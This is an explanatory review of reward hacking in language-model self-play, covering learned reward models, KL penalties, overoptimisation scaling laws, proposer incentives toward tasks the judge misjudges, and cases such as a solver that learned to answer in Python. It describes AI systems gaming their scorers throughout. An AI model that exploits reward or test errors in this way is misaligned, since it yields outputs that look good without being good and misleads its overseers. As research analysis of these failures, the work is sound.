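# Reward hacking of learned reward models in self-play, and the case for grounding in an external environment

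## Self-play, learned reward models and reward hacking

Self-play trains an AI system against itself or a copy of itself, or on exercises that it or a copy generates. It produced some of the strongest programs for backgammon and Go, and in the last few years researchers have applied it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of its appeal is that models can generate their own training data. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to address the shortage of fresh human-made data.

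A self-play system needs something to score its outputs. When the scorer is a neural network, training tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Several groups have therefore proposed taking the score from something outside the model, such as a program interpreter, a proof checker or the rules of a game.

### Reinforcement learning

Self-play is usually a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by producing outputs and having them scored. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. It assigns probabilities to moves given a board position, or to answers given a question. The system samples an output from the policy, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the *reward*, and an *update* adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward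 outputs less probable. The update depends only on the reward, not on what the reward was meant to measure. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers out of sixteen earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, and the update favours the four. If all sixteen earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the update favours none of them.

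### Two forms of self-play

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. This definition best fits the older, symmetric form, in which a program plays both sides of a game. Early examples are the draughts program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959 and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of related methods, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained its policy by playing it against an older version of itself. The reward is the result of the game, which the rules of Go determine. Because the opponent improves along with the player, the games stay hard without anyone supplying harder ones. *Beyond Games* reports no accepted standard definition of self-play outside two-player games, where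 many authors use the term for systems in which nothing plays against another version of itself.

The most important form of self-play for language models is task-setting (or asymmetric) self-play, in which a *proposer* invents tasks and a *solver* attempts them. Some papers call the proposer a "challenger" or "conjecturer" and the solver a "reasoner". *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) traces the approach to work from 2017 and 2018 in which one agent set goals for another in navigation and control problems. The two roles can be separate networks or a single one. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) used one model with two different prompts.

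*CompassPlay* (2026) describes the loop compactly. The proposer receives some past tasks, or a theorem to start from, and writes a new task. The solver makes *k* attempts at it. A checking program marks each attempt 1 or 0, and the share of successes is the solve rate, *s*. The solver's reward for each attempt is its mark. The proposer's reward is commonly 1 − *s* if *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two of eight attempts succeed, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. This is a *learnability reward*, which is given only for tasks the solver sometimes, but not always, gets right. Because the proposer's reward is computed from the solver's marks, an error in the marking affects both roles.

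Some systems also have a *data gate*, a filter that decides which invented tasks may enter training. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the tasks are short Python programs whose output the solver must predict. The strict gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest source is a *verifier*, a procedure that checks an answer by rule or by execution. It may run a program against tests, compare a number with a known answer, or pass a proof to the compiler of Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that verifiers give clear pass-or-fail results, but that they need problems with an accessible ground truth and many judge only the end result. They also note that researchers often call learned reward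 models "verifier models". Such models estimate whether an answer is good rather than testing it, so they are not verifiers in the strict sense.

No compiler can check a short story. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies by domain and found them concentrated where checking is possible, with creative writing and scientific hypotheses barely explored. For such work the usual scorer is a *learned reward model*, a neural network trained to predict how good an output is. Training on human comparisons in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a book-length introduction. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The network then learns to assign each answer a number, *r*, such that the numbers account for the choices. The link between numbers and choices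 is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where *x* is the prompt and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂. Suppose the network gives one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose the first answer. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 per cent. As Liu and colleagues note, the method constrains only differences between scores, so no particular number means "good".

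A reward model has seen only the comparisons in its training set, and a policy under strong pressure can drift towards outputs unlike any of them. The standard precaution is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

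Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. An answer that is now ten times as probable contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. With β set to 0.1, that gives a penalty of 0.23, which the reward has to outweigh. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to improve.

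The remaining source of scores is the model's own judgement. A language model can act as a *judge*, a model whose output is used as a score, when prompted for a grade. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method that *SPADE* (2026) places in the history of self-play, the model judges its own outputs and then trains on the resulting preferences. Other systems use a *self-consistency reward*, which scores an answer by the fraction of the model's answers to the same question that agree with it. If 12 answers out of 16 agree, each of the 12 receives a reward of 0.75, whether or not it is right. R-Zero, which *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) uses as its test bed, rewards its proposer through this kind of agreement and has no external verifier.

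Yu and colleagues tested nine models, two of them purpose-built reward models, on 150 comparisons involving bias towards length, formatting or tone. Without a written marking scheme, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing between two answers would give 0.5. The comparisons were meant to probe these biases, so the figures are not ordinary error rates, but they do indicate which weaknesses a policy might exploit to gain reward.

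### Reward hacking

Training maximises the *proxy reward*, a score meant to measure a quality called the *true reward*. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, reports that one reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Reward hacking typically looks like this on a chart. Other names for reward hacking or closely related problems include reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation.

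Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper that also circulates as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write *J*(π) for the reward that a policy π collects on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

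In words, some change of policy raises the score but lowers the quality. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

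A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But a robot that goes from cleaning those two rooms to cleaning all three gains both proxy and true reward. Hackability means that optimising the proxy could lower the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee this will happen. The proxy in the table also gives the robot no reason to prefer cleaning all three rooms to cleaning only the attic.

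Rewarding the robot for cleaning both the attic and the bedroom prevents hacking in this example, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The proxy then ignores only the kitchen, which is worth one point, and any gain in proxy reward is worth at least as much. This fix fails if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. One that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all probabilistic policies, a non-constant proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward is itself constant. This set includes language models, which sample their answers probabilistically.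 Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a standard almost no proxy can meet is too restrictive to be useful. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated over that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one example, a traffic simulator rewards average speed, and the trained cars block the motorway on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast but strands the cars waiting to join. In a language-model example, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training on the proxy lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty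 and raised it to 16.81 with a well-chosen KL penalty.

The definitions differ on whether a run counts as reward hacking if its true reward rises, peaks and then falls without dropping below its starting level. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count it, though the proxy and true reward are clearly hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. When interpreting experiments, it is simpler to describe reward hacking as the proxy reward rising while the true reward stagnates or falls.

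### What "collapse" can mean

Papers on self-play often report that training "collapsed", but they use the word for quite different events. Bailey and colleagues use it both for a proposer that collects reward with needlessly convoluted problems and for a solver whose answers have lost their variety. In some of the collapsed runs that Pu and colleagues report, the solver's answers converged on agreement regardless of correctness, which is reward hacking. In others, the training pool filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous, so even a correct checker could not provide a useful training signal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a "length collapse", which is also reward hacking: the reward multiplies the probabilities of successive words, which favours short answers, and the model's answers become short.

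Loss of diversity is a separate problem from reward hacking. The policy settles on a narrow range of outputs, each of which may be good, so *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure applied to one output at a time can reveal the problem. Researchers usually track it through entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found falling entropy in Absolute Zero, a self-play system that checks answers by running Python, so a learned judge cannot have caused the fall. Proposers can lose diversity too. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes questions that differ on the surface but make the same underlying demands. The distinction from reward hacking is not sharp, because if the designer wanted variety, losing it also lowers the true reward.

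Training can also collapse because of how the training samples are built. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how an environment will respond. Its training collapsed quickly when long interactions were cut into several samples with the same opening, and taking one sample from each interaction solved the problem. The paper lists reward hacking, in the form of a model praising its own output, as a separate failure with different remedies.

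Sometimes a model scores badly because it cannot do the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds with an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In one world, a hazardous short cut always lowers the hidden reward but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the short cut whether or not it was supervised, and earned 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden reward. In another world, the two rewards are identical, so there was no gap to exploit. The model scored −34.12 there, out of a possible 40 or so, because it navigated poorly, partly by misjudging its position relative to the lava.

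Telling these failures apart requires a measure of quality that was not used as the reward. A collapsed run is not by itself evidence against learned scorers. The questions are whether a learned scorer makes self-play fail where a different scorer would not and, if so, whether an external environment fixes the failure.

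## Why self-play makes a learned reward model easier to exploit

A policy can learn to exploit a learned reward model with or without self-play. The argument that self-play makes this easier depends on five premises, some better supported than others.

| Premise | Standing |
|---|---|
| 1. A learned reward model errs most on inputs unlike its training data. | Measured in simulations |
| 2. Optimisation moves the policy towards those errors. | Proved in simple models and measured; a fall in quality often follows, but not always |
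| 3. In task-setting self-play, the tasks move towards the errors as well as the answers. | The incentive follows from the objective; its strength in practice is only plausible |
| 4. A judge that shares weights with the player shares its mistakes. | Plausible |
| 5. An equilibrium under a learned referee solves the referee's game, which may not be the intended one. | True by definition; how close training comes to an equilibrium is unclear |

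Most of the measurements use a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, a large, fixed "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the training data for a smaller proxy reward model. The policy trains on the proxy, and the researchers track its scores under both models. The gold score serves as a measurable true reward, but the gold model is itself a neural network. The results therefore show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and human judgements may be harder for a proxy to imitate.

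### Premise 1: errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses an idealised case with a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent of one another. Comparisons among some of these answers give no information about the rest, so the best estimate of any other answer's reward is the overall average. Real reward models do better because they generalise from one answer to similar ones, but how far they generalise is an open question.

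Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers affects overoptimisation in small models. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labelled pairs of the policy's answers. The first proxy reward model was trained only on answers from the starting policy. Once the trained policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 nats from its starting point, its gold score fell below zero. The researchers then collected comparisons on the newest policy's answers, trained a fresh proxy and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. This held even when each proxy was trained only on the latest batch, which was no bigger than the first, so the improvement cannot come only from having more data and must also depend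 on training the proxy on the policy's current answers.

Unfamiliar inputs need not produce extreme scores, however. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found no clear sign of extreme values. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings, using a method adapted from attacks on chatbots. The best one they found scored about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary text. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so higher-scoring strings may exist. The premise that errors are most common on unfamiliar inputs also doesn't imply that familiar inputs are safe. Reward models make errors on ordinary answers too, as their biases towards length and formatting show.

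### Premise 2: optimisation moves towards the errors

The learned reward *r* is the true reward *U* plus an error ε. Training responds only to *r*, so it favours a high-scoring output whether the score comes from *U* or ε. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) call the part of the update that comes from ε the "hacking gradient". The argument so far is arithmetic and needs no assumption about the error.

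Gao and colleagues measured what happens to the true reward. They trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters against proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where π_init is the policy before training and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The constant *a* sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how soon the gains run out. The slope of the curve is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, which is zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The curve returns to zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*), which is always about 2.7 times as far out. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, values chosen for illustration, the curve runs as follows.

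| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy is no better than before training, even though the optimiser has raised the proxy score throughout. The peak is very sensitive to *b*, and changing *b* to 0.2 moves it from *d* = 10.3 to *d* = 54.6. In the experiments, *a* was nearly the same for every size of reward model, so larger reward models helped mainly by lowering *b*. The formula fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

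Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method was *d*(*a* − *bd*). They chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

These experiments used GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended and partly explained the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs, and follows the same formula, in methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that scoring with several reward models at once reduces the problem, and newer mitigations have followed.

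The biggest addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Moving the policy further helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, after which the comparisons contain too little information to guide further improvement. The proof covers the idealised model with independent rewards. Experiments to test the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square-root form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, too close to distinguish the two. Results for the two larger proxies favoured the square root. If the law holds, increasing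 the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not include reinforcement learning.

Moving towards errors need not lower quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, an answer's expected true reward always rises with its proxy score, though by less. If the error and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. The falling part of the measured curve therefore needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues propose that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, a judge is exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest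 scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so strong selection on the score ends with mediocre answers.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can fall as training on a proxy continues. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it. Sliding still raises the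 proxy reward, but it may lower the true reward.

Optimising a proxy reward does not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials with randomly generated rewards in small grid worlds and other simple environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. That rate is weak evidence about language models. The researchers also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward falls, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer rarely knows. The rule prevented every fall in their tests, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

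### Premise 3: the tasks move too

In ordinary RLHF the prompts come from a fixed collection. The policy can change its answers, but it cannot choose questions that the reward model handles badly. Task-setting self-play removes this restriction. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, write the game between proposer and solver as

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{proposer}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{solver}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\,q\sim\pi_{\text{proposer}},\;a\sim\pi_{\text{solver}}}\big[r(q,a)\big]$$

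where *q* is a task and *a* an answer. The solver raises the expected score and the proposer lowers it. In practice the solver writes several answers to each task, and the proposer's reward is minus their average score. The intention is that the proposer will look for tasks the solver cannot yet do.

With *r* = *U* + ε, the proposer's reward for a task is minus the average true quality of the answers, minus the average error. The proposer can therefore raise its reward by finding tasks that the solver does badly or tasks whose good answers the judge scores too low. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and three kinds of task are available.

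| Task | True quality of answers | Judge's score | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Misjudged | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The hard task is the useful one because the solver can still improve on it, but the proposer receives 0.5 more reward for the misjudged task.

Such an advantage can compound quickly under exponential weighting, a simple learning rule that multiplies the weight of each kind of task by e raised to the power of its reward in each round. The 0.5 difference in reward multiplies the ratio of misjudged to hard tasks by e^0.5, or about 1.65, per round. If the proposer starts with 999 hard tasks for every misjudged one, misjudged tasks grow from 1 in 1,000 to half of the total in ln(999)/0.5 ≈ 13.8 rounds, and to 96 per cent after 20 rounds.

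This is an illustration, not a model of any real system. It assumes that the advantage stays at 0.5, the judge never changes, the solver does not adapt and nothing constrains the proposer. A rule with steps a tenth as large would need about 138 rounds. In real systems too, a rare kind of task can become common quickly if it consistently earns higher reward.

The effect on the solver depends on how the judge errs. If every answer to a misjudged task scores 0, the solver learns nothing from that task under GRPO. If the judge gives a few strange answers higher scores, the solver learns to write strange answers.

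There is good reason to doubt that self-play always makes a reward model easier to exploit, because the proposer and solver are opponents. When the reward model overrates the solver's answers to some kind of task, the proposer earns less from that kind and moves to other tasks. The proposer therefore works against the solver's exploits, and only tasks with underrated answers attract it. This protection fails if one trick earns the solver high scores on nearly every task, because the proposer then has no better tasks to choose. Kuba and colleagues saw something like this with one reward model, when the solver began answering most requests in Python.

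Many proposers also have a different reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) notes that self-play systems make distinct choices about how to reward each role. A learnability reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate and the reward is 0 if *s* is 0, would give the proposer nothing for the misjudged task in the table. But it would reward a task that the judge marks erratically. If the solver gives eight good answers and the judge accepts two of them at random, the proposer receives 0.75, the same as for a hard task marked correctly with that solve rate. The proposer therefore has an incentive to find tasks that the judge marks inconsistently, rather than tasks that it consistently misjudges.

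The incentive therefore follows from the objective. Its strength in practice depends on how often a proposer happens to generate tasks that the reward model misjudges, and on whether those tasks earn more reward than tasks that are actually hard.

### Premise 4: shared weights, shared mistakes

Some systems use one network as both solver and judge, so the same learned error can produce a wrong answer and cause it to be accepted. For example, suppose the solver gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and the judge would accept a wrong answer on 20 in 100. About 4 wrong answers earn a reward if the two sets of mistakes are independent, but all 20 do if the mistakes fall on the same questions. Majority voting among a model's own answers has a similar weakness, because an error that most of the answers share wins the vote.

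Wang and colleagues extend the argument to training over time. They hypothesise that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them, and that an AI judge passes its own biases on to the models it trains. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a policy and a separate reward model that change together, but leave the case where the two share weights to future work.

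The premise is also open to serious doubt, because a model's mistakes as a judge may only partly overlap with its mistakes as a solver. Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one, so a model may reliably reject mistakes that it often makes. Asking it to grade against explicit criteria may also draw out knowledge it did not use when answering. If so, self-judging can still provide a useful signal. Shared weights are a reason to expect correlated errors, but experiments are needed to measure how strong the correlation is. Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge is an intermediate case, because the copy starts with the same mistakes but training cannot alter its judgements.

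### Premise 5: the referee defines the game

A pair of strategies is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In Go, the rules determine who gains, so a program near equilibrium is good at Go. With a learned judge, the scores determine who gains. An equilibrium is then, by definition, a solution to the game that the scores define, which may differ from the game the designer intended. The size of the problem depends on how much the two games differ.

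Suppose the judge's score is within *m* of the true reward for every task and answer. Call a solver optimal if its average reward against the worst-case proposer is as high as possible. A solver that is optimal under the judge's scores then falls at most 2*m* short of the true optimum, because the scores can be up to *m* too high for that solver and up to *m* too low for the best alternative.

Suppose a judge is right about 999 tasks in 1,000. With a fixed set of prompts, the task it gets wrong counts for only a thousandth of the average, but a proposer that is free to choose tasks can set that one every time. The judge in such a game therefore has to be accurate on the worst task the proposer can find, whereas training on fixed prompts only requires accuracy on average over those prompts. By Premise 1, learned reward models are weakest on unfamiliar inputs, which is where that worst task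 is likely to be.

Self-play can reward the wrong behavior even when the judge is not learned and marks every answer correctly. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a proposer that earns the most reward when the solver succeeds with some target probability. The proposer has a "dominant strategy" if it can write a question that the solver gets right with that probability whatever the solver does. If the target is one half, for example, it can ask for the result of a hidden coin toss, which teaches the solver nothing. For this reason, the paper argues that self-play should not fully explore this game, although full exploration is the aim in two-player zero-sum games.

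That remark also points to the premise's main weakness, which is that training runs usually stop long before an equilibrium. A system may go through a long period of useful training first, much as the true reward rises before it falls in Gao and colleagues' curve. The description of the end point is certain, but a designer can't use it to predict how many steps that period will last.

### Can a KL penalty contain the problem?

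Kuba and colleagues apply the KL penalty to both the proposer and the solver in self-play. The penalty on the proposer is meant to stop it from producing meaningless adversarial strings.

With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For the misjudged tasks from Premise 3, a reward advantage of 0.5 therefore raises their ratio to hard tasks by a factor of at most e^(0.5/β). Misjudged tasks level off at 13 per cent of the total with β = 0.1, and at 96 per cent with β = 0.05. The penalty limits their growth, but the limit is very sensitive to β. The penalty also depends on distance from the reference model, not on error, and moving from 1 misjudged task in 1,000 to one in two increases that distance by only about 2.8 nats.

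Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail much more badly when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Then, however high a score and however small a KL divergence we choose, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true quality is almost unchanged.

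Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*² for every *t* above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 20 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs also gains about 20 points, but its divergence is only about 0.001 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than 0.4 points with a divergence of 0.08 nats.

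Open reward models do not seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling 7B-alpha's scores on text from a language model were close to normally distributed. They also calculated that producing the best string from their search 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. The proof therefore describes a possible failure that the researchers did not observe. It matters more for rewards that can take extreme values, such as trading profits, and a designer can rule it out by capping the reward.

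Kwa and colleagues also show that true reward can grow without limit under a weak enough penalty if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. However, the falling curves seem to contradict the independence assumption. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues did obtain a small gain in true reward with a well-chosen penalty, in a run that lost reward without one. Stopping in time is valuable, but it requires knowing when to stop, and the right moment may change as a proposer introduces new tasks.

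### Can retraining the reward model keep up?

If errors are most common on unfamiliar outputs, labelling those outputs and retraining the reward model should help. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in each. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimisation. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but the policy also had to restart from its original version each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from early overoptimisation, partly because their outputs had become less varied. This is a problem for self-play, which normally continues from the latest model.

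Gauthier and colleagues offer a theory of why retraining can fail, modeling the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because the policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data. A change in the policy therefore affects its future reward by changing both the outputs that are scored and how the retrained reward model scores them. Standard algorithms account for the first effect but ignore the second, which the paper calls *parameter steering*.

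In the simplest case, the reward model learns to match the true reward of each output. The missing term is then approximately

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and the last factor measures how easily training changes the score. The term is negative for an overrated output, because retraining will lower its score. A policy that took this into account would have less reason to move towards errors. Without the term, a cycle can develop. The policy moves to overrated outputs, retraining corrects their scores, and by then the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model knows poorly. The researchers call the outcome *alignment collapse*.

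They first tested this in an artificial task with a known optimum, using a reward model with two layers of 32 units. With ordinary retraining, the policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, but adding the missing term led it to the optimum. Two simpler changes, widening the reward model's layers to 256 units and training on the full history of outputs instead of the most recent 50, each largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the window of recent outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The collapse therefore results partly from small reward models trained only on recent outputs, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about keeping all the data.

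A second test ran for 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. A separate model compared answers to 817 questions that invite false answers, and the corrected policy won 63 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. This version of the correction calculated the reward model's error from the stand-in for human preferences, which a real system would not have. A version that estimated the error from successive reward models won 55 per cent.

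The proof applies more narrowly than the experiments. It assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The researchers checked this assumption for their small network at 81 moments during training, and it was false every time. The theory identifies an effect that standard training leaves out, but it does not prove that large reward models must collapse.

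Both studies also had a fixed model that supplied fresh, reliable labels without human labelling, and both took their prompts from an existing collection. Under task-setting self-play, the reward model would need new labels whenever the proposer moved to new kinds of task, as well as whenever the solver changed its answers. If people supply those labels, self-play again depends on the human data it was meant to replace, and if the model supplies them, they may contain the shared mistakes described in Premise 4.

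## Cases with a separately trained reward model

In September 2025, Kuba and colleagues described Language Self-Play, a self-play system whose solver learned to exploit its reward model. The system uses one language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both proposer and solver, with a special prompt to switch it into the proposer's role. A separate reward model scores the solver's answers, and the proposer gets a higher reward when those scores are lower. Training uses no human-written queries.

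### A solver that answered in Python

For much of development, the researchers used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. In some runs the game eventually degenerated into nonsense. In these runs the solver often answered most queries in Python, even where code clearly did not help. The KL penalty on both roles did not prevent this. The paper does not report how often this happened or explain why the reward model favoured code.

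Self-play may not have been the main cause. Kuba and colleagues report in a footnote that, with OpenAssistant's reward model, higher reward did not bring better results on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, for any of their methods, including ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure without self-play. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on a reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks.

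### Repairing one judge with another

To stabilise the game, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model. The copy checks seven yes-or-no criteria and gives a point for each one met. Two concern the query, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the answer, such as whether it covers the core of the question and whether the user would probably like its style. The solver receives the score on top of its usual reward, and the proposer receives the average score for its query. The solver should now lose points for an unhelpful Python answer, and the proposer for a meaningless query. They found that, with this score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". The judge they added to fix the hacked one was also a learned model, and they used no external check.

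With this repair, the proposer's reward becomes the average quality score minus the average reward-model score. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the quality score is perfectly accurate. Of the three tasks described under Premise 3, the easy and hard ones would then both give the proposer a reward of 0, and the misjudged one would give it 0.9. In the real system, the two scores have different scales, and the points for a clear query do not cancel out. The quality score therefore discourages nonsense but gives little protection against tasks whose good answers the reward model underrates.

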